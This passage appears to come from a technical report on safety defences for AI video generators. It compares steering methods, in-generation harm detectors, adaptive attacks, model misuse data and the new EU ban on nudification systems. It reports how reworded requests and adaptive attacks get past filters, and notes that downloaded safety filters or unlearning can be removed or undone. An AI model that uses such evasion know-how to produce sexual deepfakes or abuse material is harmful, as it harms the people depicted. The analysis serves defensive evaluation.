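On the open model Open-Sora, 52.9 per cent of 280 harmful prompts succeeded without a defence, 29.7 per cent with rewriting alone and 22.4 per cent with both rewriting and the output check. The output check blocked about a quarter of the harmful videos that rewriting had let through. Elsewhere, the paper reports a rate of 17.2 per cent for the full system on the same model and benchmark. On Kling, the rate fell from 75.5 to 9.1 per cent. The defence took about 17 seconds per video. Harmless videos kept their quality scores,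 but these scores don't measure how many harmless videos the output check would block.

### Moving the prompt's embedding

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, left the words alone and changed the vectors that the text encoder makes from them. The operator first lists harmful concepts, and the vectors for these concepts define a set of harmful directions. SAFREE then leaves out one token of the prompt at a time and measures how far the average of the remaining vectors lies from those directions. If this distance is more than 1 per cent above the average for the other tokens, the missing token was pulling the prompt towards harm, and SAFREE replaces its vector $p$ with

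$$p_{\text{safe}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

$P_C$ picks out the part of the vector that points in the harmful directions, so $(I - P_C)$ removes that part. For example, if the vector is (3, 4) and the harmful direction is the first axis, removing that part leaves (0, 4). $P_I$ then keeps the result within the range of the prompt's own vectors, so that the altered token still fits with the other tokens.

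SAFREE uses the altered vectors for only some of the denoising steps. The number of steps is

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\,(1 - \cos(p,\, p_{\text{proj}}))$$

Here $p$ is the whole prompt, $p_{\text{proj}}$ is the prompt after projection, and the cosine measures how similar the two are. The sigmoid maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If projection changes nothing, the cosine is 1 and the formula gives 5 steps. If it turns the prompt's vectors by a right angle, the cosine is 0 and the formula gives 7. The number of steps therefore varies with the prompt, but within a narrow range. A last component weakens some of the broad patterns in the latent during the same steps.

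Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on CogVideoX and an older model, ZeroScope, with 296 harmful prompts. GPT-4o judged 16 frames from each video. The table shows the share of videos it found unsafe.

| Type of harm | CogVideoX | CogVideoX with SAFREE | ZeroScope | ZeroScope with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 75.8% | 30.3% | 51.5% | 18.2% |
| Animal abuse | 92.6% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 37.0% |
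| Terrorism | 76.0% | 56.0% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| Violence | 80.1% | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.6% |
| Racism | 73.3% | 64.4% | 73.3% | 57.8% |

On CogVideoX, SAFREE removed 60 per cent of the sexual videos but only 12 per cent of the racist ones. Nudity has an obvious harmless counterpart, the same person clothed. Racism may depend on how people in the scene treat each other, in which case removing one concept is less likely to help.

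Later tests have given conflicting results on whether SAFREE works on video. In the T2VShield study it had almost no effect on CogVideoX, where 55.3 per cent of harmful prompts succeeded with it and 55.6 per cent without. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a newer steering method, reports that SAFREE cut the rate on a CogVideo model from 62.1 to 36.5 per cent. The two teams share several members, and both took their prompts from T2VSafetyBench. The results may differ because SAFREE can remove only the concepts its operator names, and the teams may have given it different lists.

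The results for harmless videos differ in the same way. In the T2VShield study, SAFREE left the scores for smoothness and realism unchanged. In the SafeCA study, harmless videos made with SAFREE scored only 0.19 on SSIM, which measures visual similarity to the undefended video and equals 1 when the two are identical. SAFREE may therefore have done very little in the first study and a great deal in the second. Yoon and colleagues measured its effect on harmless content only for still images, where the match between picture and caption barely changed.

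### Weakening the attention to unsafe words

SafeCA acts on the video model's cross-attention, the part of the network that determines how strongly each word affects each position in the video. Liang, Qiu and colleagues compared 128 reworded harmful requests with 128 harmless ones and found that the two groups' attention patterns diverged more with each denoising step, especially in the deeper layers. The difference is clearest at the end of denoising, but by then it is hard to reverse, so SafeCA intervenes in the first 60 steps.

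The operator first runs harmless prompts through the model (about 64 are enough) and records the average attention and its spread in the 16 most informative layers. During a new run, SafeCA measures how many standard deviations a word's attention lies above the harmless average. If this number, $z$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, SafeCA multiplies the word's vectors by

$$e^{-0.7\,(z-\tau)}$$

With $z = 3$ and $\tau = 1$, the factor is $e^{-1.4}$, so the vectors shrink to about a quarter of their size. A second factor reduces any attention more than 0.2 standard deviations above the harmless average. A third removes up to 5 per cent more if the overall pattern looks unusual. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds about 0.1 seconds per video.

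SafeCA reduced the attack success rate from 52.3 to 23.4 per cent on the Open-Sora model and from 62.1 to 27.6 per cent on CogVideo, preventing more than half of the attacks that succeeded with no defence. In the same test, the rates with T2VShield were 29.5 and 34.3 per cent. The paper's headline reduction of about 20 per cent is relative to T2VShield. Requests reworded with four published methods succeeded between 26 and 61 per cent of the time without SafeCA, and between 10 and 24 per cent with it.

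Harmless videos changed a lot, with an SSIM score of 0.34. The second factor may be part of the reason. If attention values follow a bell curve, about 42 per cent of ordinary values lie more than 0.2 standard deviations above the average, and SafeCA would reduce all of them. But a low SSIM score doesn't mean a worse video. The motion stayed just as smooth, and the measured change in meaning was small. Someone who asks for a dog in the snow would probably still get a good video of one, but a different video. T2VShield changed harmless videos about as much, with a score of 0.38.

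Liang, Qiu and colleagues expect SafeCA to have trouble with harm that a prompt only implies over a long sequence of events. TrajShield tries to forecast that kind of harm. An operator could use both, since one changes the prompt and the other changes how the model responds to it.

### Why removal and detection are different measures

Safe Latent Diffusion, a steering method made for images, works through classifier-free guidance. Besides the usual predictions, the network predicts the noise for a text that names harmful content. If the prediction for the user's prompt comes too close to the harmful one, the sampler pushes the picture away from the harmful content. The two predictions differ a lot at the start, so the sampler waits a few steps before pushing, to keep the changes to the picture small.

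Pang and colleagues ran it at four strengths on three video generators, using 200 sexual prompts. They also ran their own detector, Latent Variable Defense, on the same prompts.

| Generator | Nudity removed by Safe Latent Diffusion (weakest to strongest setting) | Harmful videos detected by Latent Variable Defense (3 to 20 steps checked) |
|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 52–86% | 87–97% |
| AnimateDiff | 43–78% | 90–96% |
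| VideoCrafter | 67–75% | 84–91% |

MagicTime made 172 harmful videos from these prompts. The strongest steering left about 24 of them harmful, while the detector missed about 5 when it checked 20 steps. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that these results measure different things. Steering succeeds when a video no longer contains nudity, and the user gets to keep that video, whereas detection succeeds when the system flags a video, and the user gets nothing if the system stops it.

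Both numbers can also be misleadingly high. A detector that flagged every video would score 100 per cent, and so would a steering method that turned every video plain grey. In a separate test on harmless videos, Latent Variable Defense wrongly flagged between 1 and 10 per cent on MagicTime at its best settings. Pang and colleagues say that Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting affects normal videos, but they don't measure by how much. The removal rate also covers only nudity, so a video that is still violent would count as a success.

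### Letting a detector switch the steering on

Pang and colleagues then combined the two methods, so that flags from the detector, which judges blurry previews of the unfinished video, decide when to steer. As long as the detector raises too few flags, the sampler uses ordinary guidance. When there are enough flags, it replaces the prediction without a prompt by the prediction for the harmful text:

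$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{harm}})$$

In the earlier guidance example, the network predicted 0.8 with the prompt, and the guided prediction was 1.3 at a guidance strength $w$ of 5. If the network predicts 0.9 for the harmful text, steering gives 0.8 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.3 instead. The sampler now exaggerates the difference between the prompt and the harmful content.

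The system decides at every step whether to steer, and does so if about 60 per cent of the previews so far look harmful. This would be a poor rule for stopping videos early, because on MagicTime it would flag a third of harmless videos after three steps, but only 2 per cent after 20. Stopping is final, whereas steering can end as soon as later previews look harmless. Even so, a few steps of unnecessary steering could alter the video, because the layout forms early.

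Combining steering with a detector left a smaller share of harmful videos than steering alone at the weak and medium settings, though Pang and colleagues published the shares only as a bar chart. In their examples, weak steering with a detector succeeded on some videos where medium steering alone had failed, covering the body with clothing or flower petals. The background stayed much the same in the example with petals. The combination doesn't save time, because the generator completes all 50 steps and decodes a preview at each one.

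### What each mistake costs

The earlier example of 10,000 MagicTime videos, 100 of them harmful, gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If the service stops every video that Latent Variable Defense flags after five steps, 13 harmful videos reach users and 495 people with legitimate requests get no video. If it steers the flagged videos instead, those 495 people get altered videos. When steering works 86 per cent of the time, about 12 of the 87 flagged harmful videos stay harmful, so about 25 reach users, including the 13 that weren't flagged. With the weakest steering, which works 52 per cent of the time, about 55 harmful videos reach users.

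This calculation assumes that steering removes other kinds of harm as well as it removes nudity, and that it still works when it starts after step five. SAFREE's results for racism suggest that the first assumption is too optimistic. Even so, the choice depends on the kind of harm. Allowing twelve more sexual videos of real people would be hard to justify as a way to spare 495 customers a refusal, but allowing twelve more bloody scenes in a tool for horror films might be acceptable.

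Some requests also have no harmless version close to the original. A fabricated video of two rival candidates hugging is harmful because of who is in it, so steering would have to replace the candidates. Refusing the request is more honest than giving the user a video of two strangers.

Users know when a service has refused a request, so they can complain or explain what they meant, but they may not notice when it has steered one. Someone who asks for a fight scene that the rules allow, and gets two men shouting, may conclude that the model is bad at generating fights. A teacher who asks for a reconstruction of a battle could show a class a misleadingly gentle one. The service can avoid this by telling users that it changed the request, which is easy with TrajShield because the new prompt is ordinary text. A service that uses SAFREE or SafeCA could list the words it weakened, but users would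 still not know how the video would have looked otherwise.

Steering without telling the user may make the filter harder to test, because a refusal shows that a wording has failed, while a harmless video could also mean that the model followed the prompt poorly. But steering requires generating a complete video on every attempt, whereas stopping at step five would save nine tenths of the denoising.

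An operator could use both responses. It could immediately stop videos with the most serious kinds of harm, steer borderline videos and tell the user, and stop a steered video if the detector keeps flagging it. Pang and colleagues argue that their detector can catch what steering misses, but when they combined the two in an experiment, they used the detector only to trigger the steering. They also trained the detector's classifiers on videos made without steering, so an operator would first have to check that the classifiers still recognise harm in a video partly altered by steering.

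## How reliable are these detectors outside the test set?

Latent Variable Defense learned to recognise harm from videos that three small generators had made from ordinary text prompts. Pang and colleagues also tested it on reworded requests, where it worked well, and on videos made from pictures, where one of its settings was nearly useless.

### Reworded requests

Pang and colleagues reworded 200 sexual prompts using four variants of an automated method that searches for wordings a filter will pass. They made videos from the new prompts, discarded the harmless videos, and ran the detector on the rest. The table shows the share of harmful videos the detector caught, as a range over the four variants, with the rate for the original wording in brackets.

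| Steps checked (η) | MagicTime | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78–86% (87%) | 85–91% (90%) | 79–90% (84%) |
| 5 | 83–91% (88%) | 82–92% (91%) | 81–91% (88%) |
| 10 | 85–91% (91%) | 86–96% (93%) | 93–95% (89%) |
| 20 | 91–99% (97%) | 92–97% (96%) | 93–96% (91%) |

Rewording made little consistent difference. The detector's worst result was 78 per cent, on MagicTime after three steps. After 20 steps, it always caught more than 90 per cent. On VideoCrafter, it did slightly better on reworded requests than on plain ones after 10 or 20 steps. Each variant had only 74 to 156 prompts, so a five-point gap can mean a difference of only four videos.

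This test included no harmless videos, so the figures Pang and colleagues call accuracy are true positive rates. The false positive rates from the main test should still apply to ordinary customers, because the voting thresholds stayed the same.

A bigger gap is that the test used rewordings found by searching for ways past other filters. Latent Variable Defense played no part in that search, so the rewordings weren't chosen to produce videos it would miss.

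Collections of reworded requests also go out of date. *InGuard* compares several on five recent image generators. One collection, tuned against older generators, produced pornographic pictures only 1 to 26 per cent of the time. Descriptions based on real photographs, which were not written to evade anything, did so 31 to 77 per cent of the time. An old collection therefore poorly represents what a determined user would send to a current model.

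Averages over several collections can hide poor detection on one of them, too. When Li and colleagues ran In-Generation Detection, which uses the predicted noise, on the image generator Z-Image, it caught about 80 per cent of harmful requests on average but only 37 per cent in one collection of reworded requests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had caught 94 per cent of that same collection. Someone trying to evade a filter can choose whichever rewording method works best, so the lowest figure is more relevant than the average.

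### When the attacker knows the detector

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the detector works and looks for an input that produces harmful video and gets past it. Pang and colleagues assume that users can see the service's output but not the generator's internal values. These users can still learn from each attempt whether the service stopped it. The researchers didn't test how well a user could use this feedback to get past Latent Variable Defense. Li and colleagues tested their detector, CSTI, only on existing collections.

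*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) reports what appears to be the first adaptive test of an in-generation detector. The system works on still images. A small network scores the estimated clean latent for harm every few steps, and a second network uses the score to set how strongly to steer the image away from harm. The table shows how well the detector did on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

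| Test | AUC (guessing gives 0.5) | Harmful examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 4% |
| Attack that ignored the detector | 0.91 | 9% |
| Attack aimed at the detector | 0.87 | 13% |
| Attack aimed at the detector and the steering together | 0.83 | 17% |

The miss rate roughly quadrupled, though the detector still caught five out of six harmful examples in the hardest case. Han and Lee call the detector robust, which is fair for this test, but they attacked their own system and limited how much each attack could change. A stronger or more patient attacker might do better.

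The attacks also required access to the generator's internal values, which customers of an online service don't have. People who run a generator on their own computers do have it, but they could just remove the detector. A customer could try rewording requests until this detector passes them, but that attack remains untested.

The detector's miss rate depends on how Han and Lee defined harm. They trained it to imitate two existing image classifiers and measured its mistakes against those classifiers' scores, so harmful content that all three failed to flag wouldn't count as a miss. They checked the final pictures with another classifier, which flagged 28, 31 and 35 per cent of them as harmful under the three attacks, even with the steering on. This test has no matching figure without an attack, so it doesn't show on its own how much of this harm the attacks caused.

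In a separate experiment, Han and Lee introduced the harm partway through the run. When it began with 35 of the 50 steps left, 28 per cent of the final pictures were harmful, compared with 60 per cent without a safeguard. When it began with only 15 steps left, the figures were 48 and 65 per cent. The system has fewer chances to respond to late harm, and a detector that makes its only decision at step 15 or 20 could not catch it.

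*SafeGuider* (2025), which describes a safety control for image generators, gives a reason to expect some resistance to adaptive attacks. It argues that a request must keep enough harmful meaning to produce a harmful picture, but that evading the control means removing that meaning. Attackers with full knowledge of SafeGuider succeeded at most 1.84 per cent of the time. However, that rate counts only harm that a nudity detector recognised, and SafeGuider looks for harmful meaning in the text embedding, not in an unfinished picture.

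The same conflict should apply to a detector that reads the forming video, since a harmful video has to become harmful at some point. But it applies only at the steps the detector checks. An attacker who finds a video that looks harmless until step 20 and harmful afterwards has satisfied both goals.

### From text prompts to uploaded pictures

To test image inputs, Pang and colleagues gave 200 harmful images to AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter and kept 180 harmful videos from each. They reused the classifiers they had trained on videos made from text, with no retraining, and kept the generators' weights the same, so only the type of input changed.

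The table shows the true positive rates on AnimateDiff. The strict rule ($\lambda = 1$) requires a flag at every step, and the looser rule ($\lambda = 0.6$) requires a flag at 60 per cent of steps.

| Steps checked (η) | λ = 1, from text | λ = 1, from a picture | λ = 0.6, from text | λ = 0.6, from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 61% | 97% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 48% | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 81% | 24% | 96% | 86% |
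| 20 | 74% | 21% | 95% | 87% |

With 20 steps and the strictest rule, the share caught fell from 74 to 21 per cent. The looser rule still caught 87 per cent. VideoCrafter's results changed much less, from 66 to 58 per cent with the strict rule and from 94 to 97 per cent with the looser one. Pang and colleagues write that the looser rule keeps the rate above 95 per cent when the system checks many steps, but their table supports this only for VideoCrafter.

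When every classifier must agree, a small drop in each one's detection rate causes a large drop in the combined rate. If 20 classifiers each catch 98.5 per cent of harmful videos and their mistakes are independent, all 20 flag a harmful video $0.985^{20}$, or 74 per cent, of the time. If each catches 92.5 per cent, all 20 flag it only 21 per cent of the time. A drop of six percentage points per classifier would therefore be enough to explain the result.

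But the mistakes can't have been fully independent. If they had been, almost every harmful video would have got the 12 flags the looser rule needs at that error rate. Instead, 13 per cent got fewer, so at least nine of the 20 classifiers labelled each of those videos harmless. Some pictures apparently led to videos that were unfamiliar to many of the classifiers at once.

An operator choosing a threshold from the results on text prompts could easily have picked the strict rule, because with 20 steps on AnimateDiff it stopped almost no harmless videos, while the looser rule stopped 12 per cent of them. If the service later let users upload pictures, the strict rule would miss nearly four out of five harmful videos, and the operator might not notice the problem from the false alarm rate.

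Setting the threshold in advance on a separate sample of harmless requests, as Li and colleagues do for CSTI, is good practice. It controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many harmful videos get through, so it wouldn't have revealed this problem. An operator also needs harmful examples for each type of input before launch. The picture test included no harmless videos made from pictures, so the looser rule's false positive rate on such videos is unknown.

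Pang and colleagues also chose the best $\lambda$ for each number of steps using the same test results they report. They had only three values to choose from, so this probably inflates the reported accuracy only slightly, but a service can't choose its threshold after learning which videos were harmful.

Every change to the system could require a new calibration. Yang and colleagues, who built FlowGuard to work with several image generators, point out that services run many models and replace them often. Using a separate detector for each model can also lead a service to apply different standards. Some changes have little effect, though. When Han and Lee ran their detector on pictures their own system was steering, its miss rate rose from 4 to 6 per cent.

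### One million requests

Even a detector that works as well in use as in testing can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 10,000 (1 per cent) would produce harmful videos and 990,000 would produce harmless ones.

With 20 steps on MagicTime, Latent Variable Defense had a true positive rate of 0.99 and a true negative rate of 0.98. If it screened 10,000 harmful videos and 990,000 harmless ones at those rates, it would stop 9,900 of the harmful videos and 19,800 of the harmless ones. With three steps, the rates were 0.91 and 0.90, and it would stop 9,100 harmful videos and 99,000 harmless ones.

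If $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. This gives 33 per cent for the better setting and 8 per cent for the faster one. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, even the better setting's flags would be right just 5 per cent of the time.

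A second check can help a lot if the service blocks a video only when both checks flag it. Suppose an output check catches 95 per cent of harmful videos and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless ones, roughly the rates that OpenAI reported for violence on Sora 2. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the results are:

| Early detector | Second check | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked | Correct blocks |
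|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | none | 9,900 | 19,800 | 33% |
| 20 steps | output check | 9,405 | 594 | 94% |
| 3 steps | none | 9,100 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 3 steps | output check | 8,645 | 2,970 | 74% |

The second check removes 97 per cent of the false alarms but also lets through 5 per cent of the harmful videos that the detector had caught. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a harmless video that the early detector wrongly flags may well look like a harmful one, and then the output check is more likely to flag it too.

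Pang and colleagues measured one such combination. After three steps on MagicTime, adding an output detector cut false alarms from 10 to 5 per cent of harmless videos, and the share of harmful videos caught fell only from 91 to 90 per cent. In the example, 49,500 fewer people would be wrongly refused and 100 more harmful videos would get through. The output detector was weak, so a better one might have helped more.

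Adding a second detector doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. On VideoCrafter, it cut the false alarm rate after three steps only from 13 to 10 per cent. The rate would have been below 5 per cent if the two detectors had made independent mistakes and the system had required both to agree. On MagicTime, adding the second detector raised the false alarm rate after five steps from 5 to 9 per cent, and the true positive rate from 87 to 92 per cent. Requiring both detectors to agree can't raise either rate, so the system must have combined their outputs in some other way.

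The drawback is that the service has to finish every flagged video, so the early detector no longer saves generation time. It only reduces the number of videos that need an output check, from a million to 29,700 or 108,100. As a compromise, the service could let flagged runs continue for a few more steps and check them again, since later previews corrected many early mistakes on MagicTime.

Khatri and Prabhu suggest that a flag could start a manual review instead of blocking the video. If a reviewer took 30 seconds per video, 29,700 flags would take about 250 hours and 108,100 would take about 900. Reviewers might judge difficult cases better than a classifier, but customers would have to wait for the review.

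### New and disputed kinds of harm

All of these rates depend on the labels being right and the test covering the harms that matter. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more categories of harmful video than their five, and that their detector could miss new types. They invited the labellers to suggest other categories, but no suggestion got enough agreement.

A new type of harm wouldn't lower the detector's measured accuracy, because the test set would contain no examples of it. An operator would have to learn about it from another source, such as user reports or an output check that follows a broader policy.

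Even familiar categories depend on judgement. Pang and colleagues describe one group of videos in their pornographic category only as a sleeping naked man. One of the two groups in their political category shows Donald Trump talking, and their violent category includes armed soldiers on a battlefield. Many services would allow similar scenes in a film about a painter, a political comedy or a news report.

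The labelling method also hides disagreement, because the rule for each category counts only the people who called a video unsafe. Suppose six people watch a video of a nude statue coming to life, and two call it unsafe and pornographic. The video meets the rule for the pornographic category, although four of the six had no objection. The researchers also applied their own judgement and might have removed such a video, but a classifier trained on the final labels can't learn how divided the viewers were.

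Khatri and Prabhu labelled clips mainly by source, and two people checked those from adult websites. This avoided many disputes over labels but left their detector with little guidance on nudity in art or medicine.

Grading content by severity can help, because a service can then choose the level at which to refuse. *InGuard* grades the pornographic and gory prompts in its test set this way, but its detector for unfinished pictures only decides whether a picture is pornographic or gory. Raising the detector's threshold wouldn't reliably let milder pictures through, because a detector can be very confident that a tasteful nude is a nude.

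### Harm that depends on identity or consent

Sometimes the video alone doesn't determine whether it is allowed. In an example from *InGuard*, the policy forbids pictures of Doraemon, a robot cat, but allows Nobita, a boy from the same series, and characters that merely look like Doraemon. Nothing about the pictures themselves makes one character forbidden and another acceptable, so the detector has to apply a list that someone chose.

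The same problem is more serious when a video shows a real person. Latent Variable Defense can stop a deepfake because it is pornographic, but it doesn't check whether the person shown consented to it.

Suppose a service allows adult content if the people shown have consented. It receives requests for 100 sexual videos of recognisable people, of whom 90 have consented and 10 haven't. If nothing on screen distinguishes the two groups, a detector that uses only the video will on average stop the same share of each, so its true positive rate will equal its false positive rate, whatever its threshold. More training examples wouldn't change this, but a record of who has consented could, if the service could reliably match it to the people in the videos.

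Whether a video is news or satire can also depend on information outside it. A realistic clip of a politician making an absurd promise may be harmless on a comedy channel but misleading when someone posts it as news. The user decides where to post it after the generator has finished, so a detector that runs during generation can't account for that decision.

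## Who can use such a detector, and what does the law require?

A detector inside the generator works only if whoever runs the generator wants it there. Pang and colleagues assume this in their threat model, which defines who the attacker is and what they can do. In this model, users receive only the finished video, while the model's owner can read every intermediate value and wants to prevent misuse.

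In a hosted service, the model runs on a company's computers and customers use it through a website or an app, so they can't switch off the detector. OpenAI's layered checks and Runway's live moderation rely on the same separation. With a downloadable model, the user controls the software, so someone who wants a harmful video can leave the detector out.

Because Latent Variable Defense leaves the generator's weights unchanged, a hosted service can add it without retraining the model. But anyone with a downloaded copy can delete the detector and get back the original generator. A safeguard built into the weights is harder to remove than a separate component like this one. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, note that users could disable the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion with a small edit to the code.

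Some operators that host a model won't want to use a detector. A business can download a model, put it behind a simple website and sell fake nude videos of real people. It could install a detector as easily as Runway could, but the detector would block the videos it sells.

### Which models people use for sexual videos

Kamachee and colleagues looked for the video models used to make sexual content found online. They chose ten families of downloadable models that each had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, on Civitai (the main site for sharing models specialised in sexual content), and on an archive of Civitai's models.

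The table shows five of the ten families. Each cell gives the family's share of ordinary results, then its share of sexual ones.

| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | 90.6% / 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | – |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 4.9% |
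| LTX-Video | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |
| CogVideoX | 7.9% / 0.6% | 0.8% / 0.7% | 0.04% / 0.02% |

Wan has the largest share of sexual results on Civitai, and its share of sexual results is larger than its share of ordinary results in all three columns. Kamachee and colleagues say the next three families are also used disproportionately for sexual content, but the evidence is weaker because each family's sexual share exceeds its ordinary share in only one column.

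Researchers have tested several detectors on CogVideoX, but that model hardly appears among the sexual results. Cao and colleagues used small Wan-based generators, which are closer to what people run. Detectors remain largely untested on the larger Wan models.

The table gives counts of search results, not of videos made, and most sexual videos may not be abusive. Kamachee and colleagues assume that people use the same models to make sexual content in general and to depict real people without consent. All ten model families are downloadable, so the table can't show how much abuse comes from hosted services.

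For comparison, the researchers repeated the Reddit count with Grok Imagine, a hosted generator whose operator, xAI, deliberately allows sexual videos. It accounted for 12.7 per cent of the sexual results and a larger share of the ordinary ones. They collected these data in November 2025. Weeks later, users misused Grok's image editor to digitally undress real people, and at the peak it produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. xAI controlled the model and could have blocked those images, so preventing such misuse depends heavily on the operator's choices.

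### The rise in AI-generated abuse videos

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, runs Europe's largest hotline for child sexual abuse material. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos accounted for 3,443 of these, up from 13 the year before. Since the total grew by less than the number of videos did, the foundation must have found fewer still images than in 2024.

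The AI videos were also more severe, with 65 per cent falling into the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of videos made without AI (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). Many showed real, recognisable children, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). Analysts found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a Dutch-language news report listed on the foundation's website, apparently from October 2026.

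These figures measure what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked, but they are still strong evidence that the problem has grown. They don't identify the generators, so they aren't strong evidence that any particular kind of model is responsible. Kamachee and colleagues call downloadable models a key driver, citing earlier work by the foundation.

### What the developer of a downloadable model can do

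A developer can't force anyone to keep a detector running, but it can make the model itself worse at producing harmful videos. The best-documented way is to remove sexual material from the training data. Stability AI did this with the second generation of Stable Diffusion, after training the first on largely unfiltered material from the internet. It published no details about sexual content in the training data for the next generation, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues compared the three on Civitai:

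| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual material in training data | largely unfiltered | filtered | not reported |
| Search results for sexual images | over 179,000 | 128 | 300,000 or more |
| User-modified models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per non-sexual model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200 from the first generation to the second. But the ratios in the last row imply that non-sexual models also fell, from roughly 76,000 to 930, so people largely abandoned the second generation for all purposes. Some may have left because of the filtering, but users also complained that the second generation was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The ratio, which accounts for the drop in overall use, fell by a factor of only 2.5. Filtering probably helped,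 but much less than the raw counts suggest.

How well the developer filters the training data also matters. Alibaba reported that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data for Wan 2.1, but people still use Wan for sexual videos more than any other downloadable family of video models. Alibaba gave no details and didn't reply to the researchers' questions, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong.

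Even a well-filtered model can learn to make sexual content if someone fine-tunes it, meaning trains it further, on a small set of examples. Developers can instead try to remove the ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. Kamachee and colleagues report that fine-tuning or carefully chosen prompts can partly undo most unlearning methods. A method that Abdalla and colleagues published in 2025 withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. Most of this research covers image generators.

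Developers can also offer a model as a hosted service first, watch how people misuse it, and release the weights later. An in-generation detector could help during that period, because its flags would show developers what the model can produce while they still control it.

Few developers report doing any of this. None of the ten in the study mentioned unlearning or a staged release. Two reported filtering sexual content from training data, and two reported testing for it. CogVideoX's developers were among the two in both cases, but they reported these measures only in a brief email. None reported testing whether fine-tuning would bring sexual content back. The researchers read only English-language reports, so they may have missed some measures.

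Kamachee and colleagues argue that such efforts are worthwhile even while unfiltered models remain available, because small obstacles still deter people, especially as many of those who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite piracy research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent.

The comparison has a weakness, because one skilled person can fine-tune a model and share it, and a teenager can then use it without any skill. The obstacle therefore works better if sharing sites also remove such models. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite removal requests.

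### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

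A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market or into service, breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

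A general-purpose video generator is therefore legal even if it could produce such material, as long as its safeguards are good enough. The ban doesn't cover gore, political fabrications or pornography that shows no identifiable person, so it applies to only a small part of what the detectors described earlier are meant to catch.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's commentary, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million.

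### Which safeguards count as adequate

The regulation leaves the choice of safeguards to the provider. One recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the articles, suggests cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering prompts, classifying content, restricting use and detecting abuse. Detection during generation isn't named, but it is a way of classifying content. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Neither the article nor the recital sets a maximum error rate.

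A provider that relies only on a prompt filter could struggle to meet this test. Under the recital, providers should allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification, and rewording a request needs none. William Fry makes a similar point about relying only on contract terms. An output check may well be enough, so the ban gives providers a reason to examine the video, but not necessarily before it is finished.

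The fines also give providers a reason to set low thresholds, because a provider risks a large penalty if its detector misses forbidden videos, but these provisions include no penalty for blocking harmless ones. Customers who make lawful adult content are the most likely to have their videos wrongly blocked, because consent isn't visible on screen. Under the recital, the provider of a system intended for intimate material of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent.

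A detector for child sexual abuse material is difficult to train because it needs examples to learn from, and an operator can't freely generate videos that are illegal. The regulation allows exceptions under national law, including for testing whether a system complies with the ban, but the recital on those exceptions doesn't mention training a detector. An operator might instead combine a pornography classifier with one that estimates age, though age may be hard to judge from a blurry preview.

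### How the ban applies to downloadable models

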